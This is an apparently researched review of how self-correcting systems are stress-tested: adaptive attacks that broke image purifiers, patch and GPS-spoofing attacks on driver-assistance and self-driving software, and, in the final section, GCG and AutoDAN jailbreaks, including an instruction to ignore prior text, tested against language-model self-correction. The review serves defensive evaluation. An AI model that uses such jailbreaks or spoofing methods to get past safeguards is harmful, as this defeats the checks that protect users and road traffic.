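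Better security doesn't always make a system less useful. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams wrote protective software around one fixed model. The most secure entry lost 5.7% of its contests, compared with 29.6% for the organisers' baseline. It passed 96.7% of harmless tasks at the first attempt, and the baseline passed 97.1%. However, the harmless tasks came from different scenarios and may have been run on earlier versions of the software, so a buyer would still want both figures for the version on sale.

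## Testing classifiers that correct their inputs or activations

Image classifiers are easier to test than chatbots because every test picture has a known label, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. It is also easy to set a limit on how much the attacker can change a picture. Most of the tests below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

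Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest change the tester could find, so a better attack can only lower it. An ordinary classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured a robust accuracy of 66% for one network trained this way.

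The defences in this section run a correction each time a picture arrives, whereas adversarial training leaves the classifier fixed afterwards. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) divide these defences into two kinds in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Purification moves the picture back towards normal data before the classifier labels it. Adaptation changes the network's activations or parameters instead. Both are attractive because the designer doesn't have to foresee the attack and can often add the correction to an existing classifier.

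### Closed-loop control inside a network

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, took their method directly from feedback control. They treat the layers of a network as moments in time. The activations $x_t$ at layer $t$ are the state, the picture is the starting state, and the controller adds a correction $u_t$ before each layer $F_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t)$$

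Unlike a thermostat, a classifier has no set target, because the right label is not known in advance. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that ordinary pictures produce activations near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Using only clean pictures, they trained a function $E_t$ for each layer that compresses the activations and then reconstructs them. Normal activations come through almost unchanged, so the reconstruction error $\|E_t(x_t) - x_t\|$ measures how far the activations are from the manifold.

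For each new picture, the system then does the following:

1. It runs the picture through the network with every correction set to zero.
2. It adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all the layers, plus a penalty on large corrections.
3. It works backwards through the layers to find how each correction should change to reduce that total.
4. It updates the corrections, repeats the cycle several times, and labels the picture using the corrected activations.

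Chen and colleagues worked out the remaining error exactly for a simplified linear network whose layers preserve distances. They split the attacker's change into a part $z^{\parallel}$ along the surface of normal data and a part $z^{\perp}$ at right angles to it. After $t$ layers the squared error is

$$\alpha^{2t}\,\|z^{\perp}\|^2 + \|z^{\parallel}\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

where $c$ is the weight of the penalty on large corrections. With $c = 1$, three layers reduce the first term to 1/64 of its original size, but the second term doesn't shrink at all. The range of correction is therefore unlimited in some directions and zero in others. Chen and colleagues expected attacks to lie mostly at right angles to the surface. That is plausible for an attack made without regard to the correction, but an attacker who knows about it can push along the surface instead.

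The original tests of closed-loop control used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping each pixel's total change within a set limit. With a limit of 2 steps out of 255, PGD reduced the accuracy of the network without correction to 0%, and closed-loop control raised it to 50%. At the usual limit of 8 steps, the best version of closed-loop control reached 11% accuracy.

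A follow-up paper, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022), compares the method to self-healing computer chips. Sensors on these chips monitor performance, and a control circuit adjusts voltages or currents to compensate for manufacturing variation. But manufacturing variation isn't chosen to get past the sensors, whereas an adversarial input can be chosen to get past the correction.

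### A network that settles at stable points

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, built the correction into the network's own dynamics. A conventional network first turns the picture into a list of features, $z(0)$. The features then change according to a differential equation,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

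where $f$ is a small trained network. After a time $T$, a final layer reads the label from $z(T)$.

An equilibrium is a point where $f(z) = 0$, so the state does not change. Here, it is stable if a state that starts close by moves back to it. In one dimension, $dz/dt = -kz$ has a stable equilibrium at zero, and an error of size $\delta$ shrinks to $\delta e^{-kT}$ after time $T$. With $k = 1$ and $T = 5$, less than 1% of the error remains. In many dimensions, the test uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how $f$ responds to small changes in each feature. All its eigenvalues must have negative real parts.

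Kang and colleagues penalise the network during training unless each diagonal entry of the Jacobian is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This guarantees stability without computing eigenvalues, which would be slow. They also fix the final layer so that the classes point in directions as far apart as possible, which leaves more room around each equilibrium.

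The guarantee has two limits. First, Kang and colleagues prove that no continuous $f$ can make nearly every point in a continuous region a stable equilibrium, because if a point's neighbours are all equilibria too, a state pushed onto one of them stays there. Their training therefore only encourages features to lie near stable points on average. Second, the theory covers only small changes to the features. The attacker changes the picture, and the layers that extract the features can turn a small change in the picture into a large one in $z(0)$.

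One experiment seems to support the theory strongly, but its results may instead reflect a weakness in the attack. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from 5% with $T = 5$ to 31% with $T = 7$ and 79% with $T = 8$, as the features had longer to settle. In the one-dimensional example, however, the factor $e^{-kT}$ that shrinks the error also shrinks the gradient. An attack that follows gradients can then fail even if a slightly different push would carry the features into the region of another class.

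### Why repeated correction misleads testers

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three causes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and a defence that corrects its input can have all three.

The gradient can vanish over many steps. If each of 40 correction steps multiplies it by 0.8, about 1/7,500 of it is left. If the factor is above 1, the gradient explodes, which makes it equally useless. A step can also block the gradient completely. Rounding does this because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the measured slope is zero. And if the correction uses random noise, an attacker who follows the gradient from one run learns to beat only that run's noise, which the defence won't use again.

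The remedy for a blocked gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. A purifier $g$ returns a picture close to the one it received, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that it does nothing. For a classifier $f$,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

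The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker runs it many times on the same picture and averages the gradients, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid computing a gradient through the purifier by searching only among pictures that the purifier leaves unchanged.

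Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. They reduced the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a purifier, to 9% on CIFAR-10. Three years later, Chen and colleagues still compared their method with PixelDefend's original figure of 78%.

Masking often leaves signs in a defence's published results. One sign is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although they use less information about the model. Kang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show this pattern. They added their stable layer to an adversarially trained classifier and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The black-box attack in the set was the weakest of the four without the layer but the strongest with it, reducing accuracy to 62%,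 compared with 64%, 71% and 83% for the three gradient attacks. In another test, pictures prepared against a plain network reduced accuracy to 34%, compared with 56% for a direct attack. They acknowledged that masking might be the reason for this difference.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a classifier is safe. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient obfuscation, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that other researchers had started to treat them as a sufficient test, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

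### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences in 2022, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its random draws. The nine were the two adaptation methods described above and seven purifiers. One purifier, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020), adjusts the picture until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. Another, by Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), adds noise to the picture, removes the noise with a trained network, and averages the classifier's answers over ten runs.

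| Defence | Computing time, compared with no defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Same classifier undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (Kang) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control (Chen) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Matching altered copies (Shi, Holtz and Mishne) | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Noise and denoising (Yoon, Hwang and Lee) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
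| ATLD+, one step guided by an attack detector | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-Purifier, several steps guided by an attack detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Pushing the picture away from every class | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Restoring natural image structure | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Raising confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The closed-loop control row uses the smaller limit of 2 steps out of 255. Its "reported" figure comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test; the original result was 50%. Chen and colleagues had released no trained networks, so Croce and colleagues trained one and searched for settings that roughly matched the published results.

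Five of the defences were added to a classifier that was already robust. None improved it, and four weakened it by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The smallest losses, measured on about 1,000 pictures, are better read as no gain than as real harm. For the stable neural ODE, Lee and Kim later found a larger loss by computing its gradients directly. They measured 49.3% with the defence and 53.7% without it. A correction can do harm, for example, by moving a picture that the classifier barely got right across the boundary into another class.

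AID-Purifier appeared to raise accuracy by nearly 7 points, to 56.0%, when attacks were prepared against the undefended classifier. When attacks targeted the complete system, accuracy was 43.8%, which is 5.5 points lower than without AID-Purifier.

The defence that changes a picture to raise the classifier's confidence in its first answer could never have worked, because it reinforces any mistake the attacker has already caused. The apparent gain came entirely from masking. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with an attack that uses only the predicted label, which succeeded equally often with and without the defence.

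An adaptive attack on closed-loop control only needs to produce a wrong label, however large the corrections are. Chen and colleagues had argued that such an attack was infeasible, partly because it would have to make all the corrections zero. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its corrections, treated them as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass through the network. Accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

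One attack on the purifier of Shi, Holtz and Mishne averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images to push the whole correction path towards a wrong label. Accuracy under this attack was 3.7%.

Some of the errors in the original tests were basic. By default, AutoAttack returns the unmodified picture when it fails to fool a classifier. Several teams ran it on a robust undefended classifier and then tested their defence on the pictures it returned, most of which were unmodified.

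Yoon, Hwang and Lee's purifier raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, and Lee and Kim measured 33.5% in a separate test. These figures are only about half of what adversarial training achieves, and the purifier needs 176 times the computing time for each picture. But the results suggested that adding noise and removing it was more promising than the other corrections, and the best-known later purifier uses the same idea.

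### DiffPure and its re-evaluations

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. It first mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x^* = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

and then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more noise there is. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as noise is added, so enough noise will drown any small change. Too much noise also erases the frog or the ship, so the designer has to find a level in between.

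Nie and colleagues tested their defense, DiffPure, against an adaptive attack. Computing an exact gradient requires storing the result of every denoising step, which takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little storage. In this test, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 5.4 percentage points higher than that of the best adversarial training.

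Lee and Kim suspected that the adjoint gradients were inaccurate. Their alternative removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the whole computation fits in memory and the attacker can differentiate it directly. They obtained very different results for DiffPure depending on the attack:

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81% |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74% |
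| AutoAttack with direct gradients | 64% |
| PGD with direct gradients, averaged over randomness | 47% |

BPDA was the weakest of the four attacks, although Athalye and colleagues had introduced it to expose gradient masking. It computes gradients as if the purifier left its input unchanged, which is a poor approximation when the purifier is a long chain of random steps. *ADBM* (2024) computed full gradients and measured 45.8% robust accuracy, compared with 71.3% in the original evaluation.

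Lee and Kim also found that some apparent improvements to diffusion purification made it worse. One earlier defence steered the denoising to keep the result close to the input picture. At its strongest, this steering raised accuracy on clean pictures from 88% to 94% but cut robust accuracy from 38% to 7%, presumably because staying close to an attacked picture preserves the attack. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier reduced the classifier's robust accuracy from 69% to 58%. Lee and Kim's own design, which purifies each picture eight times with increasing noise, reached 56%, 10 points below adversarial training with a network of the same size.

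All these tests purified each attacked picture once. Because the noise is random, the same picture may be labelled correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues pointed out in *DiffHammer* (2024) that an attacker can resubmit the picture. If it fools the system in 10% of purifications, it has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once in ten submissions.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used this stricter count with more accurate gradients. They found errors, including mismatched time steps and missing terms, in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients through diffusion purifiers. They also averaged gradients over up to 128 random draws, because averaging over only a few gives an unreliable direction for the attack. Robust accuracy fell below 17.2% when one failure among several purifications counted as a successful attack. This figure isn't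 directly comparable with the 46% from single purifications, but it is more relevant to an attacker who can keep resubmitting an input.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the failures. The diffusion model is itself a neural network with exploitable errors, and an attack that follows gradients through it steers the denoising towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This contradicts designers' assumption that a diffusion model always returns something close to a natural picture. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but not how often it will succeed, so the evidence that these defences fail still comes from measurements.

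A better way to use a random purifier is to purify many copies of the input and take a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that this gave partial protection within the usual limits on pixel changes. They then dropped those limits and tried smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, chosen to be hard for a person to notice. Robust accuracy fell to around 0% even with the vote. Because this attacker may make larger changes, the result shows that the defence fails against this kind of attack, but it is weaker evidence about the original CIFAR-10 test.

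### Purification now

Newer purifiers do better, at least in their designers' tests. *TARO* (2026) tried the smooth attack on two standard diffusion purifiers, which both scored 0.0%, and on its own method, which was substantially more robust. It averaged gradients over 20 random draws, as did the tests of *NADD* (2026), another new purifier. DiffPure's figure fell considerably when testers improved the gradients, so these results need confirmation from someone trying to break the defences, with more draws and repeated submissions.

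These attacks take a lot of computing power. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one on a small purifier with nine denoising steps. The attack took two days on two high-end GPUs and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 pictures that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The researchers abandoned an earlier attempt, which trained a separate network to imitate the purifier, after about 2,000 GPU hours. Croce and colleagues suggest that corrections requiring a lot of computing power could be worthwhile if attacking them takes even more. That might deter someone who needs thousands of altered pictures, but it probably wouldn't stop someone who needs only one.

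Purification is still useful against attackers who don't know about it, and on present evidence this is its safest use. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), both DiffPure and a newer purifier restored much of a classifier's accuracy on images prepared against the classifier alone. Against attackers with full access, adversarial training has performed better on CIFAR-10, and it adds no computation to each prediction.

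The same problem also affects AI agents that view web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning images of online shop pages before an agent used them. When the attacker didn't know about the cleaning, robust accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with a little added noise. When the page's owner designed the attack for the method the agent used, the figures fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

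Purifiers for text have had less scrutiny. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes extending the attacks on DiffPure to text as straightforward, but found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main diffusion-based text purifiers.

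## Testing vehicles that steer by sensor feedback

A car that keeps itself in its lane has a known target, the centre of the lane, whereas an image classifier does not. The car measures its distance from the centre, steers to reduce it, and repeats this many times a second. If a false measurement will make the car steer the wrong way, an attacker doesn't have to push it further than it can correct.

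Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane and a false GPS signal shifts its measured position 0.5 m to the right. The controller steers left until the measured position is back at the centre. The car is now 0.5 m left of centre, but the controller keeps it there because the measured error is zero. If the attacker increases the shift to 2 m, the car ends up 2 m left of centre. The steering logic is correct throughout, and a more precise controller would follow the false signal more closely.

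### A patch on the road

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds the lane lines with a dashcam and steers between them. Because the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong, they counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. To leave its lane, the car had to move 0.735 m sideways on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road.

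Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot with a printed patch that resembled a dirty road repair and made the detected lane bend to one side. Designing the patch required full knowledge of the software. The patch also had to work over many camera frames, because OpenPilot limited how fast the steering angle could change, and one bad frame would move the car by only 0.3 mm at 45 mph. Once the car starts to turn, the camera sees a different part of the road, so they simulated the car's movement while optimising the patch. A 12 m patch made this way succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while one optimised for single frames never succeeded. With 36 m patches, the success rates were 100% and 50%.

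The main test used 40 short clips from real drives in California, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. The attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time with the least visible patches and 100% of the time with the others, and the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. Sato and colleagues also tried five ways of cleaning the camera image, including JPEG compression and blurring. At settings that didn't disturb normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

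The researchers then installed OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry, fed false lane positions into the software and put cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it used the same lane detector that the attack had corrupted. The collision warning came on in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged.

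### A filter that rejects large errors

A self-driving taxi has no driver to take over and must know its position on a map to within centimetres. Most designs combine GPS, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and lidar laser scans matched to a stored map. A filter predicts the car's position and compares each new reading with the prediction. It discards readings that are too far off and moves its estimate part of the way towards the others.

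A toy filter might reject GPS readings more than 1 m from its predicted position and move its estimate 20% of the way towards those it accepts. It would reject a false reading with a sudden 10 m error. But if an attacker keeps every reading 1 m to the right of the current prediction, the filter accepts them all, and its estimate shifts by 0.2 m per step until it is 10 m off after 50 steps.

Now add a second sensor that the attacker can't influence, and let it remove 10% of the existing error at each step. The error $e$ follows

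$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 0.2$$

and stops growing at 2 m, where the 0.2 m that the sensor removes equals the 0.2 m that the attacker adds. This only works if the filter always accepts the second sensor. If the 1 m rule applies to that sensor too, the estimate is 1.04 m off after seven steps, and the filter starts to discard the correct readings as outliers.

| Steps | GPS only | Second sensor always accepted | Second sensor under the 1 m rule |
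|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 | 2.0 m | 1.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 20 | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 50 | 10.0 m | 2.0 m | 9.6 m |

The detection threshold therefore limits how fast the estimate can drift, but only the independent sensor limits the total drift. Even a 2 m limit may be too high, since a car can leave a local road after drifting about 0.9 m. Reducing the threshold to 0.44 m would keep the drift just below 0.9 m. But if genuine GPS readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the filter would then discard 27% of them, up from about 1%.

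### False GPS signals against combined sensors

Real filters adjust both the correction share and the rejection threshold to match their uncertainty. In one dimension, if the prediction has variance $P$ and the reading has variance $R$, a standard Kalman filter moves a share $P/(P+R)$ of the way towards the reading. A common outlier test rejects readings more than $1.96\sqrt{P+R}$ away from the prediction. The toy filter's 20% share and 1 m threshold correspond to $P = 0.052$ and $R = 0.208$ square metres. If the prediction becomes less certain and $P$ quadruples, the share rises to 50% and the threshold to 1.26 m. An attacker can then shift the estimate by 0.63 m per step, about three times the previous 0.2 m.

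In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues found this weakness in the positioning software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They first searched for the most damaging false GPS signals in each ten-second window of a real drive. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack couldn't shift the estimated position by the 0.895 m needed to leave a local road. In 14%, it caused errors of more than 2 m. In those windows, the error grew exponentially until the filter rejected the correct lidar readings, as in the last column of the table.

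An attacker in a following car can't see when the filter is uncertain. In FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker therefore starts with a small constant shift and watches how the car moves. When the car has drifted far enough to touch a lane line, the attacker increases the shift rapidly. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recordings of real drives, starting at every possible moment and allowing two minutes each time. On every recording, it would have driven the car off the road in at least 97% of cases and onto the wrong side in at least 91%, after about 30 seconds on average. They tried random shifts on one recording, and these would have driven the car off the road in 3.7% of cases and onto the wrong side in 0.2%.

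These rates are high partly because Shen and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings and reported the best one for each recording. When they chose the settings using four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the average success rates were 84% and 81%. An attacker would need about 42 practice rides of 90 seconds each, in cars of the same model, to find such settings.

### Independent sensors as a defence

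Shen and colleagues suggested checking the estimated position against a camera that detects lane lines. Shen, Luo and colleagues built this defence, LD³, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023). It compares the camera's estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre with the estimate from the combined sensors. At each check it adds the difference to a running total and subtracts 0.6 m, without letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1 m.

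An attacker can therefore maintain a difference of 0.6 m indefinitely, or reach 0.7 m for a single check, which is about enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker strikes during a rare camera error that works in their favor, the difference could reach 1.29 m. LD³ still lets some error go undetected, but it limits that error to a known size that a designer can compare with the lane width.

LD³ detected all 562 attacks on recorded drives without a false alarm. This somewhat overstates its performance, because Shen, Luo and colleagues chose the alarm settings using the same recordings. A separate night drive of about 25 km also produced no false alarms, but it was too short to rule out a rate of one every 8 km. False alarms matter because each one makes the car stop in its lane.

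The car also has to steer while it stops. When it braked but still steered by the corrupted position, more than 75% of attacks on one highway recording succeeded despite being detected. LD³ combines the two sources, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation, and every car using this method stopped inside its lane. A full-size test vehicle travelling at up to 4 m/s (9 mph) stopped within 10 cm of the lane centre. Without the defence, it drifted more than 2 m before the researchers stopped it by remote control. The lane lines in this test came from a map and the vehicle's true position, so the test shows that the response works but provides little evidence about how well the camera detects lanes.

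LD³ also handled an attack on the lane detector alone. Shen, Luo and colleagues left out simultaneous attacks on GPS and the camera, which they considered too difficult at present. An independent sensor helps only if the attacker can't control or predict its readings. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) describes an attack on cars that check GPS against their inertial sensors. The attacker mounts equipment with its own inertial sensor on the car and uses it to keep the false GPS signals from triggering the check.

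The second sensor must also measure the quantity under attack. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated a newer version of OpenPilot and inserted errors of the size that patches had caused in earlier studies. This method tests the safety features, but not whether a patch would still fool the newer camera software.

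| Safety features in use | Accidents prevented: false distance to the car ahead | Accidents prevented: false steering |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking on the corrupted data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 second | 53% | 78% |

An independent distance sensor solved the distance problem completely but made almost no difference to steering, because it doesn't measure the car's position in the lane.

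Adding safety features sometimes led to more accidents. When both kinds of error occurred together, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while a driver with emergency braking and software limits on extreme commands prevented about 50%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues blame the braking system, which overrides the driver. But a driver with the software limits and no emergency braking prevented 38%, so the limits may be the larger cause.

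### Attacks on current driving systems

Many newer driving systems use a single trained network to turn camera images and navigation data into a path. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, SimLingo and TCP, in simulation. The attacker drives ahead of the victim vehicle and shows images on a rear-mounted screen to lead it to a different destination without a crash. A rear camera records how the victim steers, and software uses this to choose which of five prepared images to show next. The victim's navigation keeps directing it back to the original route, and the attacker's feedback loop keeps cancelling that correction.

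The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each model. Across both models, it worked on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection but only 20 of 26 with three, since each intersection gives the victim another chance to recover. The attack assumes the attacker has the victim's model or a similar one. Heavy rain, or sunlight reflecting off the attacker's vehicle, could also make the attack fail.

Sun and colleagues tested one defence, which smooths areas of the camera image with unusually sharp detail. It reduced successful attacks from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In the four additional failed attacks, however, the victim vehicle had already followed at least 98% of the attacker's route. Sun and colleagues didn't tune the attack images against the smoothing, so an attack designed to overcome it might do better.

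Research on GPS attacks has moved towards studying slow drift like that in the toy example. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) proposes a detector for many small shifts in the same direction, which are much harder to notice than one jump. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a false path can evade position filters if it fits the roads and the car's actual motion. It therefore compares the manoeuvre that GPS implies, such as a left turn, with what the cameras show.

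### Do simulated attacks overstate the danger?

For legal and safety reasons, none of these teams put a malicious patch on a public road or sent false GPS signals to a self-driving car in traffic. An attack on one component may have no effect on the whole car. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined this possibility for attacks that hide objects such as stop signs from a camera. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), it found that even attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could fail once tracking, planning and control were included.

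Tests on commercial cars give some reason to doubt that adversarial inputs can defeat automatic correction. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that existing attacks worked every time against some functions of some systems, but much less often overall than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so hiding a sign briefly may not be enough.

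Simulation can also understate the danger. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the best GPS attack on Apollo shifted its position estimate by less than 8 cm, whereas the same search on a real recording found errors of more than 2 m. Sensor noise makes the filter uncertain enough to exploit. When the test included the car's steering response, FusionRipper's success rate on the real recording fell only from 98% to 97%.

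Physical tests have confirmed parts of the camera attacks. Sato and colleagues photographed a printed patch on a model road at 1:12 scale, and OpenPilot's steering command was within 5% of the intended angle. Sun and colleagues steered a small robot car indoors with images on a phone screen. The attacks are therefore unlikely to be software artefacts, but these tests don't establish a success rate at road speed.

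Recorded drives are limited as evidence because the next camera frame stays the same however the car steers. Sato and colleagues had to distort their recordings to imitate the car's movement. *AD$^2$* (2026) avoids this problem by attacking complete driving systems in a simulator with traffic, where each steering decision changes what the cameras see next. A test of a system that corrects itself by feedback needs both this closed loop and realistic sensor noise. A full-size car on a private track would provide both.

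## Testing a model that criticises its own answer

A language model that checks its own answer often relies only on its own judgement, whereas a car can check its position against a second, independent sensor. The model drafts, criticises and revises its answer until it finds no more faults or reaches a set number of rounds.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction in which a model acts as its own critic, as distinct from correction with outside feedback from a person, another model or a tool.

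Suppose a model has written a program to sort a list of dates. As its own critic, it rereads the program and judges whether it is correct. With outside feedback, it runs the program and checks whether the dates come out in order. Nothing in the user's request can make this test pass a program that fails to sort. But an attacker could still ask for a program that sorts correctly and also deletes a file, and it would pass because the test only checks the order of the dates.

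### Correction as learning from feedback

In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model can improve an answer without any change to its weights. They describe each round as a triple $(x, y_i, r_i)$, where $x$ is the query, $y_i$ is the response and $r_i$ is a reward giving the critic's verdict. By the last round, the model's context contains a small training set, with the good and bad answers marked.

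Their theory covers a much simpler task than writing text. The answer is a list of numbers, the right answer is a linear function of the query, and a response with a smaller error earns a higher reward. If the critic ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, a standard method of learning from rankings moves the model's current answer by

$$2\eta\,(y_1 - \beta_1 y_1 - \beta_2 y_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ add up to 1, and the response closer to the current answer gets the larger weight.

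Suppose the right answer is 1, the two responses are 1 and 0, and the current answer is 0.5. Both weights are then 0.5. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the answer towards the response the critic ranks higher, to 0.6 if the ranking is correct and to 0.4 if it is reversed.

Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can carry out this self-correction step with suitable weights. The proof does not show that any commercial model does so. They also trained a small transformer on artificial tasks of this type. Its errors grew when they replaced some of the rewards with random numbers.

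They found that real language models depend on the critic in a similar way. On questions that test for social bias, they gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model, critiques with a known error rate. The accuracy of its final answers rose almost linearly with that of the critiques. With a perfect critic, the model benefited from up to three rounds, but with its own critiques it started to get worse after about one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve even when the critiques were correct.

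All these experiments corrupted the critic at random. As with Hamming's code, an attacker can do more damage with the same number of errors by choosing where to put them.

### A drop from 95% to 2%

Wang and colleagues then tested self-correction as a defence against jailbreaks. The model answered a request, labelled its answer as harmful or harmless, and answered again. The test used 100 harmful requests and three attacks: two versions of GCG, the gradient search described earlier, and AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B.

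| Attack | No defence | Check, then the request again | Check, then an instruction to refine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned to each request | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GCG, transferred from elsewhere | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 88% | 29% |

These were standard attacks on a model's first answer. Wang and colleagues report none that also tried to make the critic's check come out as "harmless", so the drop from 95% to 2% was measured only against static attacks.

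AutoDAN wasn't designed to defeat self-correction, but its success suggests what an attack designed to do so might achieve. Its prompts included an instruction to ignore everything that came before. When the system repeated the prompt after the check, the model ignored the check too, so 88% of the attacks still worked. When Wang and colleagues stopped repeating the prompt, the figure fell to 29%. They report that the model's verdicts on its own drafts were nearly always right, so a system can fail at the revision stage even when its criticism is accurate.

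The critique itself may not have caused the drop. In another variant, the model saw three other harmful requests, each with a response and a critique, and then answered the new request without critiquing its own answer. The success rate of tuned GCG still fell from 95% to 2%. GCG strings are fragile, and the extra text in front of the request may have been enough to break them.

The critic's near-perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because a critic that condemns everything is right 95% of the time when 95% of the drafts are harmful. The check was a leading question, which asked the model whether it shouldn't have withheld the response. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary use with short language exercises, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Those exercises would reveal little about whether the model refuses harmless requests.

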